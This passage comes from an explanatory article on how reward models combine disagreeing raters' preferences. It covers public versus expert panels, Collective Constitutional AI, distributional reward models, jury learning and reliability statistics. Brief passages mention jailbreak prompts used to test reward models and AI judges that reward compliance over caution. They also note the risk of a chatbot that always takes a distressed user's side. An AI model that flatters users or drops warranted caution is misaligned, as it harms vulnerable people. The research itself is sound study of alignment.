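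Buyl and colleagues measured how raters use this freedom in two public datasets of comparisons about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They tested each pair of answers against 21 principles, such as avoiding racism, being helpful and protecting free speech. GPT-4o judged which answer followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

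- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

When the principles agreed on which answer was better, the researchers counted how often the human rater had chosen the other one, and they called this rate "arbitrariness". It was 28.9% in Anthropic's data. In the Peking data it was 14.4% for overall preference, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. Reward models that the team trained on Anthropic's data scored the other answer higher in about 22% of cases.

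The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, so the raters had to decide which mattered more. Raters in Anthropic's data gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This ranking partly reflects the task, since this portion of the data was about avoiding harm. But neither dataset came with a complete list of principles or an order of priority, so the raters' choices set the priorities.

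"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for some of these choices. The researchers borrowed their 21 principles from another project, so a rater who opposed the consensus may have had a good reason that was not on the list. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since the consensus comes from its own judgments.

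The study is good evidence that raters make important value choices that nobody reviews. It does not show that the public would choose differently, and raters drawn from the public would have the same discretion. Written principles leave less to the rater's judgment, but someone still has to decide cases where the principles conflict.

### Users, citizens or everyone

A wider public could mean the chatbot's users, everyone it affects, the citizens of a country or all of humanity. A developer could also treat the whole profession as the constituency and its expert panel as a sample of that profession. Wu and Bodhwani point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that a population's average is a weighted average of its subgroups. Changing the constituency changes the weights, so the average can change even if nobody's opinion does.

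Suppose that 80% of people who have been through a mental-health crisis want a chatbot to say it is an AI, and that 40% of everyone else does. Half of the chatbot's users have been through a crisis, compared with a tenth of the country's citizens. The share in favour is then 60% among users and 44% among citizens. The table adds the clinicians from the earlier example, whose average is 42%, and again uses a β of 0.1 and an even start.

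| Constituency | Share in favour | Learned difference | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have been through a crisis | 80% | +1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for |
| Users | 60% | +0.41 | 58 to 1 for |
| Citizens | 44% | −0.24 | 11 to 1 against |
| Clinicians | 42% | −0.32 | 25 to 1 against |

A perfectly representative sample of citizens would therefore train the chatbot to leave out a disclaimer that most of its users want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions both representative samples of society and the communities most affected as sources of public input, but in this example the two groups give opposite answers. People who have been through a crisis should count for more if a person's claim to a say depends on how much they have at stake, but not if it depends on equal citizenship.

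Limiting the public to one country is also hard to defend. Gabriel argues that a practice may be oppressive even if a society widely supports it, and that advanced AI may be difficult to adapt country by country. But most people in a sample of all humanity would never use this chatbot, and about a third of the sample would live in India or China.

Matching the right population's average is not enough either. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one favouring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swapped the two groups' views would match the overall average exactly but be wrong about both groups.

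### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write a model's principles. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and those comparisons train the reward model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

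*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to guard against that. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to a group with 95% support for a statement, and the rest belong to a group with 20% support. Overall support is 70%, but the score is 0.19, far below the 0.723 that a statement needed to enter the constitution. The score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, and here the software found just two groups. Former psychiatric patients, for example, would have no separate protection unless their votes clearly set them apart.

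The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in maths and language. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but rated Anthropic's model slightly better on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

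These results show that public principles can produce a competent model, but not that the model does what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. On a test based on opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in which case following the public's principle of impartiality made its answers less representative.

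The project also shows how many decisions remain with the organisers. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and reduced the total to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. One removed statement would have required the AI to report illegal activity, which the model could not do. They kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. Huang and colleagues disclose these choices, and others can use the published data to test them. But when two of the public's principles conflicted, the researchers left the decision to the model.

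### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and said it wanted much broader input. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a study with roughly 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

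A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% is weak evidence that the public supports the document, because OpenAI selected the prompts and acknowledges that having earlier trained the ranking model on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

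OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers made the final decision on which to adopt. According to the news report *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, they accepted some proposals but did not allow political content tailored to particular audiences and put off allowing erotica for adults, although participants had supported both. There was reason for caution, since a person who judges one political message cannot see the effect of sending millions of them. But OpenAI said that changes to its higher-level rules were less likely to be adopted, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

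Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published rubrics from the same study in *CoVal* (January 2026). Participants had rated criteria for a good answer and written some of their own, which gave about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers also produced a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They tested the rubrics on new answers with 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. The rubrics predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of pairs.

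The short version shows how summarising can hide a disagreement. For the manager who did not want to hire women, the full list included a criterion that the chatbot should object on moral grounds and another that it should stay neutral and non-judgmental. Participants on average rated both positively, but the short version includes neither. Under the short version, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, point out the business benefits of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job adverts aimed only at men. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants, but they also released the full ratings, so a critic can see what the summary left out.

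In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that the company was still investing in consultations of this kind, but it did not commit OpenAI to accepting the results.

### Public aims and expert checks

The public can also be wrong about technical matters. Chi and colleagues found that lay raters often overlook endorsement, and adding more raters who overlook it would not correct the error. This is a serious objection to having the public judge individual answers, but a weaker one to letting the public decide what the answers should achieve.

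*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the aims and experts work out how a model can meet them. The public might decide, for instance, that a chatbot should comfort people without strengthening beliefs that cause them distress. Clinicians would then write rules for recognising answers that do this, or judge the answers themselves. This gives experts the work where their advantage is clearest and leaves the choice of aims to the public, who have a better claim to make it.

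Experts also make value judgments when they interpret an aim. If they are told to comfort people without misleading them, they must still decide how much comfort to give up for a small gain in accuracy. The choice of experts would still affect the reward model, since they often disagree about what counts as endorsement. Developers could show members of the public the experts' rules and some of the resulting answers, and ask whether this is what they meant. OpenAI concedes that only this kind of follow-up could establish whether its own proposals reflected participants' wishes.

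Some proposals would not separate the public from the experts. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer might give more weight to experienced raters, though this would abandon the democratic rule that every vote counts equally. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let participants identify the relevant experience themselves. They asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to difficult questions, and which of those values were wiser. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about having an abortion rose towards the top, although nobody had named these women as experts in advance. Most participants (89%) thought the result was fair. The researchers did not train a model on these values, so the conflicts that arise when a reward model has to apply them remain untested.

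## The case for keeping disagreement in the reward model

Whether a developer follows an expert panel or a wider public, its reward model usually gives each answer a single score. Supporters of a third view think it is a mistake to merge raters' opinions this way. They want the reward model to record how opinions differ, so that the developer can decide later, and openly, how to handle the disagreement.

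### What a single score loses

Majority labels make a narrow split look unanimous, and pooled scores look the same whether raters are firmly split or generally indifferent. Someone reading the scores therefore cannot tell whether anyone objected. Policy training then removes most of what remains of the minority's view. With a β of 0.1 and a policy that starts out giving two answers equally often, the answer that 40% of raters preferred appears less than 2% of the time after training.

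Merging raters' judgments can also produce a standard that none of them holds. Suppose three clinicians judge a chatbot's answers on warmth, direct advice and an AI disclaimer. The first wants warmth and advice but no disclaimer, the second wants warmth and a disclaimer but no advice, and the third wants advice and a disclaimer in a neutral tone. Each feature has two supporters, so a reward model that learns the features separately will give its highest score to an answer with all three. None of the clinicians wants that answer, and they may have good reasons not to. The third, for example, may think warmth makes a machine's advice too persuasive.

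Keeping each rater's judgments separate also lets a developer change how they are combined. The developer might later decide that safety questions need near-unanimity, or that former patients should count for more, and could recompute the scores without collecting the labels again, as it would have to if it had kept only the merged scores. Keeping the disagreement is useful only if it reflects more than careless error.

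### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) provided much of the early evidence for this view. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only merged labels. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

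The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
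| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

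Most of the causes of disagreement are matters of taste or interpretation, and taking the majority label treats them as noise. But the researchers inferred these causes from the prompts and answers, and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

The study's Bradley–Terry reward models gave the favoured answer about as high a chance of winning on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On MultiPref, training on every vote instead of majority labels cut that chance from an average of about 80% to about 67% on contested and agreed pairs alike. Using small score differences to pick out contested pairs did slightly worse than guessing.

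In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each answer. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then had a language model cast ten simulated votes on each training pair, and changed the loss so that the reward model needed a wide score difference only where those votes agreed. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63. The method needs no extra human votes for training, but the disagreement it adds is only a language model's estimate of how people would vote. The researchers also doubted whether developers should aggregate preferences at all.

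### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. In their other version, the model divides the scale into steps and predicts a probability for each step. In both, a wide spread is a warning that the score depends on who is judging or what they were asked to judge.

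Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which judgments were which. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model ranked the unsafe answer higher 25% of the time. The stepped model did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but only 13% when they compared each answer's score near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same. The hidden conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about conflicts between people who had the same instructions.

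Conflicts between people have been harder to detect. *Diverging Preferences* scored models by how often they rated a contested pair as more divisive than one people agreed on, so guessing would score 50%. The mean-and-spread model from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. A version that also learned from ties and from the strength of preferences scored 62% and 58%, and a model that predicted the spread of 1-to-5 grades scored 65% on HelpSteer2. These models carry some information about disagreement, but a developer could not rely on them to find the prompts that divide people.

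Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine how wide the spreads are, because doubling every mean and every spread in the formula above leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two rough labels for individual answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" begins at a score of 0 and "good" at 1. If 84% of judgments would place an answer above the first threshold and 50% above the second, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% would place it above the first and still 50% above the second, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

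Small reward models trained on MultiPref with these labels reached 78–82% accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. On a newer HelpSteer dataset, they reached 80–84%, compared with 79%. They also performed better in policy training. But the extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, so the measured spread partly reflects that system's standards as well as the raters'.

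A normal curve has one peak, so it cannot represent two opposed camps. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead use diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Their model starts from a random number and refines it in steps, guided by the prompt and answer, until it becomes a score. Repeating this many times produces a set of scores that can cluster in several places. When the researchers checked the model against repeated human ratings, its scores formed more separate clusters as the raters disagreed more. But the model needs scores to learn from, so for data that contain only comparisons, the team had to invent target scores a fixed distance apart.

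### Keeping a set of reward functions

Even a good spread for each answer does not show which views go together, such as whether raters who like disclaimers also like short answers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues keep several complete reward functions, each with a consistent ranking of answers and a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A.

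For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, let p* be the share of people who prefer y₁, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂(x, y₁, y₂) − p*(x, y₁, y₂))²] ≤ ε

where E is the average over prompts and pairs of answers. If ε is 0.01, the set's shares typically miss the true ones by about ten percentage points.

Suppose five raters compare an answer with a disclaimer to one without, and prefer the disclaimer three to two. A majority label records only that the disclaimer won, while a soft label records its 60% share. A calibrated set can consist of two reward functions, one that scores the answer with the disclaimer higher, weighted 0.6, and one that scores it lower, weighted 0.4. The table again assumes a β of 0.1 and an even start.

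| Treatment | What training learns | Answers with the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A score difference that grows until regularisation or early stopping limits it | Nearly all |
| Soft label | A score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 | 98% |
| Calibrated set | Two reward functions, each of which trains its own policy | 60%, if the system picks a policy at random by weight |

A single reward function's vote is either 0 or 1, so its squared error on this pair is at least (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while the calibrated set's error is zero. The soft label also preserves the 60% as a predicted probability, but policy training then magnifies that preference. The set avoids this because it never merges the two views into one reward.

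Halpern and colleagues prove that for any ε, some set with a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is ε-pairwise calibrated, however many people it represents. A simple version of the argument picks k people at random and weights their reward functions equally. The expected squared error on a pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some selection must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01. The proof assumes that a reward function can reproduce each person's preferences, and it shows only that a good set exists. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

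The researchers build the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns the vote shares, the next learns the remaining error, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve with all-or-nothing votes, and the gains levelled off at about six models. This comparison is easy to win, because it treats a single model's prediction as all-or-nothing even if the model predicts a probability such as 60%. The researchers also used the functions to rank sampled answers and found that they favoured different ones, but did not train a policy on each function.

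The functions also need not correspond to real people. Suppose the same five raters split three to two for disclaimers and three to two for a formal tone. The same three raters may want both, or one may want both, two only disclaimers, and two only a formal tone. Both cases produce the same vote shares, so a set of functions could match those shares exactly and still include a combination of views that no rater holds.

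Soft labels are simpler to use, and newer work applies them directly to the policy. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewards a policy for matching the raters' distribution of labels and gives the most contested items extra weight. That emphasis may have drawbacks. In a study of sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the raters had. Neither soft labels nor separate models of each rater reliably identified the comments that divided the raters.

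### Choosing a jury

If a developer knows who gave each label, it can model the raters individually and decide later which of them to consult. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did this for a system that detects toxic comments. It works in three steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's identity and details such as gender, race and politics. Like a film recommendation service, it uses people with similar tastes to fill gaps in what it knows about each one.
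2. The person deploying the system specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and returns the median jury's verdict.

The training data covered about 108,000 comments and 17,000 raters. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 when the model had raters' demographic details but not their identities. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from knowing who the rater was, beyond their demographic groups, which is a good reason not to treat one woman or one psychiatrist as interchangeable with another.

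Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries. On average, the verdicts of 16 of these juries differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments, mostly ones the original raters had disagreed about more. The two systems also differed in design, so some of the changes may have come from better predictions rather than the choice of jurors. The researchers did not train a chatbot, but a developer could use a jury's predicted score for an answer as a reward.

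The system can also adapt the jury to the topic, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women, and search for the smallest change of jurors that would reverse a verdict. For the three-expert disclaimer panel described earlier, replacing one expert would be enough. A jury system could show this to whoever approves the model, while a pooled reward model would not.

### Someone still sets the rule

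A chatbot has to give an answer, so keeping disagreement in the reward model only postpones the choice between views. With jury learning, whoever deploys the system picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the deployer could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a company could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would help critics but not give them a say in who is on it.

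With distributional models, the developer chooses how to turn a spread of ratings into a decision. Averaging lets a large group outweigh a small one. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range protects people who strongly object, but it can give one expert a near veto. If that expert dislikes any mention of medication, the chatbot may stop mentioning it, even to patients who need to know about it.

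The weights are also a choice. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate demographic groups and predict national survey results, and compared three ways of weighting the groups. Equal weights matched the real surveys slightly better than weights based on population size, probably because the simulations were less accurate for larger groups. A developer that wanted the most accurate prediction would therefore have ignored group size. Equal weights also depend on how the groups are defined. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

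Making the rule for combining raters' judgments explicit is better than leaving it to the loss function. A patients' group can object to a published jury or set of weights, and the developer can change either without collecting new labels. But the argument for keeping disagreement does not settle who should set the rule, so supporters of the expert panel and of the wider public can have the same dispute over that choice.

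### Three experts are still three experts

A model of an individual rater needs enough labels from that rater. If an expert prefers disclaimers 30% of the time, 20 labels leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Each of Gordon and colleagues' raters labelled at least 20 comments, and the system could compensate by learning from thousands of other people. On a panel of three, it could learn from only two other experts. Collecting more labels from each expert would solve this part of the problem, since 500 labels would reduce the margin to about four points.

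More labels from the same panel would not show what the rest of the profession thinks. Suppose again that one clinician in five favours disclaimers. A randomly chosen panel of three has a 51% chance (0.8³) of including none of them, and a model trained on that panel's labels will reflect a consensus that does not exist. If the panel includes one, the model's estimate of their share will be a third. The developer would need a panel of 14 to have a 95% chance of including at least one clinician who favours disclaimers. Wu and Bodhwani note that no choice of weights can restore a view that is missing from the data.

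Drawing 100 juries does not help either, because three experts can form only one jury of three. Every draw would be the same, and the verdict would look perfectly stable. Gordon and colleagues' interface blocks juries when a group has too few raters and prompts the user to collect more data. For small expert panels, the methods in this section can therefore preserve disagreement among the members but cannot measure how much the result depends on which members were chosen.

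### Abstaining, offering alternatives or letting users choose

One reply is that a system need not take sides. Wang and colleagues let their reward model abstain when its predicted scores are too uncertain, and a developer could send those cases to people. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a chatbot give a neutral answer or refuse, though they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make a system less useful. Abstaining also depends on detecting disagreement, which current models do poorly, and it is impossible for some choices, such as whether to include a disclaimer in an answer.

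Common tests may also discourage caution. *Diverging Preferences* examined a benchmark in which an AI judge grades answers to real users' prompts. When raters disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge always preferred compliance. A model that asked for clarification of an ambiguous prompt lost in five cases out of six. A developer that trains for high marks on such a test will tend to remove this caution from its model.

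A chatbot can also present several views. This suits someone considering a career change, but a person in crisis may need one clear instruction. The views must be ones that people hold, because a longer list is not necessarily more representative. Alternatively, the system can pick one of its policies at random in proportion to their weights, which Halpern and colleagues recommend mainly for creative work. In a mental-health chatbot, two people with the same problem could then get different treatment by chance.

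The case for letting users choose is strongest for style. Length and format caused many of the disagreements in the 2024 datasets, and a user who picks short answers doesn't affect anyone else. The case is weaker when the choice could harm the user or someone else. A distressed person might choose the chatbot that always takes their side, and a manager might choose the one that helps him avoid hiring women. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward functions small partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. The developer then has to decide which options to offer and which one to make the default.

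## How to measure dependence on who is on the panel

Supporters of all three views need to know how much a reward model would change if its panel had different members. If it would change a lot, a developer that follows experts has in effect settled the outcome by choosing the panel, and a developer that wants to follow a wider public has a poor estimate of what that public thinks. An obvious first check is how well the raters agree. Agreement is easy to measure, but it describes the ratings rather than the reward model, and some kinds of disagreement affect training much more than others.

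### The parts of a rating

Suppose that several experts grade the same chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and grade them again a month later. Every expert judges every answer, which makes this a crossed design. Each grade is then a sum of parts:

grade = overall mean + item + rater + item-by-rater + occasion

An item here is an answer. Statisticians estimate how much each part varies. The shares in this table are invented, but they add up to an agreement level close to one researchers have found among psychiatrists.

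| Part | What it captures | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some answers are better in the eyes of raters generally | 27% |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others (a level difference) | 33% |
| Item-by-rater | A rater likes a particular answer more or less than the others do, which can create an ordering difference | 25% |
| Occasion | A rater gives the same answer a different grade on another day | 15% |

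The study's design determines which parts of the variation in scores researchers can tell apart. If each expert grades different answers, a low average could come from a strict expert or from weak answers. If nobody grades anything twice, the item-by-rater and occasion parts merge, and a careless rater looks the same as one with settled but unusual views. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already answered. People changed their answer on 6.9% of these repeats, so even a perfect model of a person's views would sometimes fail to predict that person's choice.

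### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. Write V for the variance of each part, and let V(residual) be the item-by-rater and occasion parts together. For a single rater drawn from a larger pool,

ICC(2,1) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(rater) + V(residual))

With the shares in the table this is 0.27. Averaging the grades of k raters leaves the item variance as it was and divides everything else by k:

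ICC(2,k) = V(item) / (V(item) + (V(rater) + V(residual)) / k)

For three raters this gives 27 / (27 + 73/3), or 0.53.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from differences between pairs of grades:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

For numerical grades, D(observed) is the average squared difference between two raters' grades for the same item, and D(expected) is the average squared difference between any two grades in the whole table. With many raters, alpha comes out close to ICC(2,1). On a small panel, many of the pairs in D(expected) come from the same rater and so share that rater's strictness, which makes D(expected) smaller. With many items, the result is approximately

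α = (V(item) − V(rater)/k) / (V(item) + V(rater)(1 − 1/k) + V(residual))

Three raters with the variances in the table would have an alpha of 0.18, below their ICC of 0.27. If the raters' average scores differ enough, alpha falls below zero.

Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, so *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report reliability, recommends it when raters rotate between items. The review criticises the InstructGPT team for reporting only that its contractors agreed 72–77% of the time. Two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time, so 75% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

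Alpha can be low or negative even when raters mostly agree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored chatbots day by day on how far they recognised a user's delusions. Four of the chatbots never got past the first stage of the scale. Alpha for these was nominally negative, although they were among the models on which the raters agreed most. The items differed so little that a few stray grades made up most of the variance.

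### Level differences and ordering differences

A strict rater does much less harm to a reward model than these statistics suggest, provided that the model learns from comparisons. Let q be the general quality of an answer and s the amount that a rater adds to or subtracts from every grade. When the same rater judges answers A and B, the difference between them is

(q(A) + s) − (q(B) + s) = q(A) − q(B)

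The rater's strictness cancels. The item-by-rater part does not, because it takes a different value for each answer and can reverse the rater's choice.

Suppose two raters grade a large set of answers, half of them good and half weaker. The first rater gives every good answer 5 and every weaker one 4. The second gives them 3 and 2. The two raters would make the same choice in every comparison between a good answer and a weaker one, and either could replace the other without changing what the reward model learns. Yet ICC(2,1) is only 0.11 and alpha is −0.6, values that suggest very poor agreement.

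A second version of the ICC, which measures consistency, leaves out level differences:

ICC(C,1) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(residual))

The ICC(C,1) is 0.40 with the shares in the first table. If the parts follow normal distributions, two raters agree on a comparison with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ICC(C,1))/π, which here is 63%. With an ICC(2,1) of 0.27, agreement on comparisons could be anywhere from 59%, if there are no level differences, to 100%, if all the disagreement is about level. Low agreement on a rating scale can therefore make the threat to a reward model trained on comparisons look larger than it is, and the ICC(2,1) alone is not enough to work out by how much.

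In the delusions study, one rater gave higher scores on average (2.47) than the other three (2.09 to 2.21). That rater also agreed much less with the others (a weighted kappa of about 0.69) than they did with one another (0.91 to 0.95). The researchers used the median of the four scores, which removed most of the effect. Asking raters for comparisons instead of scores would also have removed it, to the extent that this rater's scores were higher by a constant amount.

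Some disagreements remain even after correcting for raters who score higher or lower overall. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared AI judges with three human experts on the average scores of nine language models. GPT-4o rated empathy 0.82 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. Its absolute agreement with them was only 0.29, but its consistency was 0.84, so it ranked the models in much the same order. On safety, absolute agreement was 0.28 and consistency only 0.48, so subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's scores would not have helped much. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only nine models, and the confidence interval for consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89. The scores are also averages over 1,000 conversations, so they are weak evidence of agreement on individual answers.

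Level differences still matter in some kinds of training. They do not cancel when a developer builds a comparison from one rater's grade for answer A and another rater's grade for answer B. They also affect any rule with an absolute threshold, such as a filter that blocks answers graded below 3. And if a lenient rater gives both answers the top grade, the grades show a tie even if the rater prefers one.

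### How many raters make a stable average

The formula for ICC(2,k) can be rewritten so that it needs only the single-rater figure, R. Psychologists know this version as the Spearman–Brown formula and have used it since 1910 to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be:

R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

When three psychiatrists graded chatbot answers for Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, the single-rater ICC was 0.269 overall and 0.087 for how well the answers set boundaries and stated the chatbot's limits. For the overall figure, three raters give 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525. To find how many raters would reach a target T, the formula becomes

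k = T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T))

Under a common guideline, an ICC of 0.75 or more is excellent. Reaching 0.75 requires averaging the ratings of nine raters if the single-rater ICC is 0.269, and 32 raters if it is 0.087.

| Raters averaged | Reliability if R = 0.269 | Reliability if R = 0.087 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

These figures are for absolute grades. If differences in level between raters do not matter, a developer can use the consistency ICC in the same formula, which reduces the required panel size. With the invented shares above, it falls from nine raters to five.

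The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how stable the average of similar raters' scores is, but it can't show whether that average is right. If lay raters all overlooked endorsement in the same answers, for example, their agreement would produce a high reliability estimate despite the shared mistake. The formula also assumes that any new raters come from the same pool and judge independently.

### Three raters and 75 comparisons

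A small dataset shows how much can depend on which raters a team hires. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) describes a way to produce test material for AI judges and checks it with human raters. Three people each compared the same 75 pairs of customer-service conversations and chose the better one in each pair on friendliness, clarity or whether it solved the customer's problem.

The first and second raters agreed on 81% of the pairs, the second and third on 71%, and the first and third on only 65%. A team that had hired only the first two might have concluded that the task was fairly clear, and would have missed that the third rater disagreed with the first on about a third of the pairs.

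Because all three raters judged the same pairs, the published counts also show who dissented. They all agreed on 44 pairs, and on the other 31 the third rater was outvoted 17 times, the first nine times and the second five times. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 81% and 65% agreement about one time in 60, or somewhat more often since we are looking at the largest of the three gaps. Uncertainty explains part of the disagreement. Two raters agreed more often when both said they were certain, but they still disagreed on 15% to 25% of those pairs.

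A second panel of three had an alpha of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for the first, though the confidence intervals overlap. The second panel judged a different set of 75 pairs, so either the raters or the conversations could explain the difference. Having both panels judge the same pairs (a crossed design) would have separated these explanations. All six raters were software engineers or computer science researchers at Chang and colleagues' company, and nobody trained a reward model on their choices.

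### Panel resampling

Even a full breakdown of the variance does not show which disagreements a reward model will learn. One expert may mark down a particular answer for an odd reason, and over thousands of answers such quirks mostly cancel out. Another may prefer every answer that includes an AI disclaimer, and the reward model will pick that up. Both count as item-by-rater variance. The direct way to find out what a change of panel would do is to make the change and train again, which is the idea behind panel resampling:

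1. Recruit more experts than the panel needs, for example 12 for a panel of three, ideally at random from the constituency. Have all of them label the same pairs, and some pairs twice.
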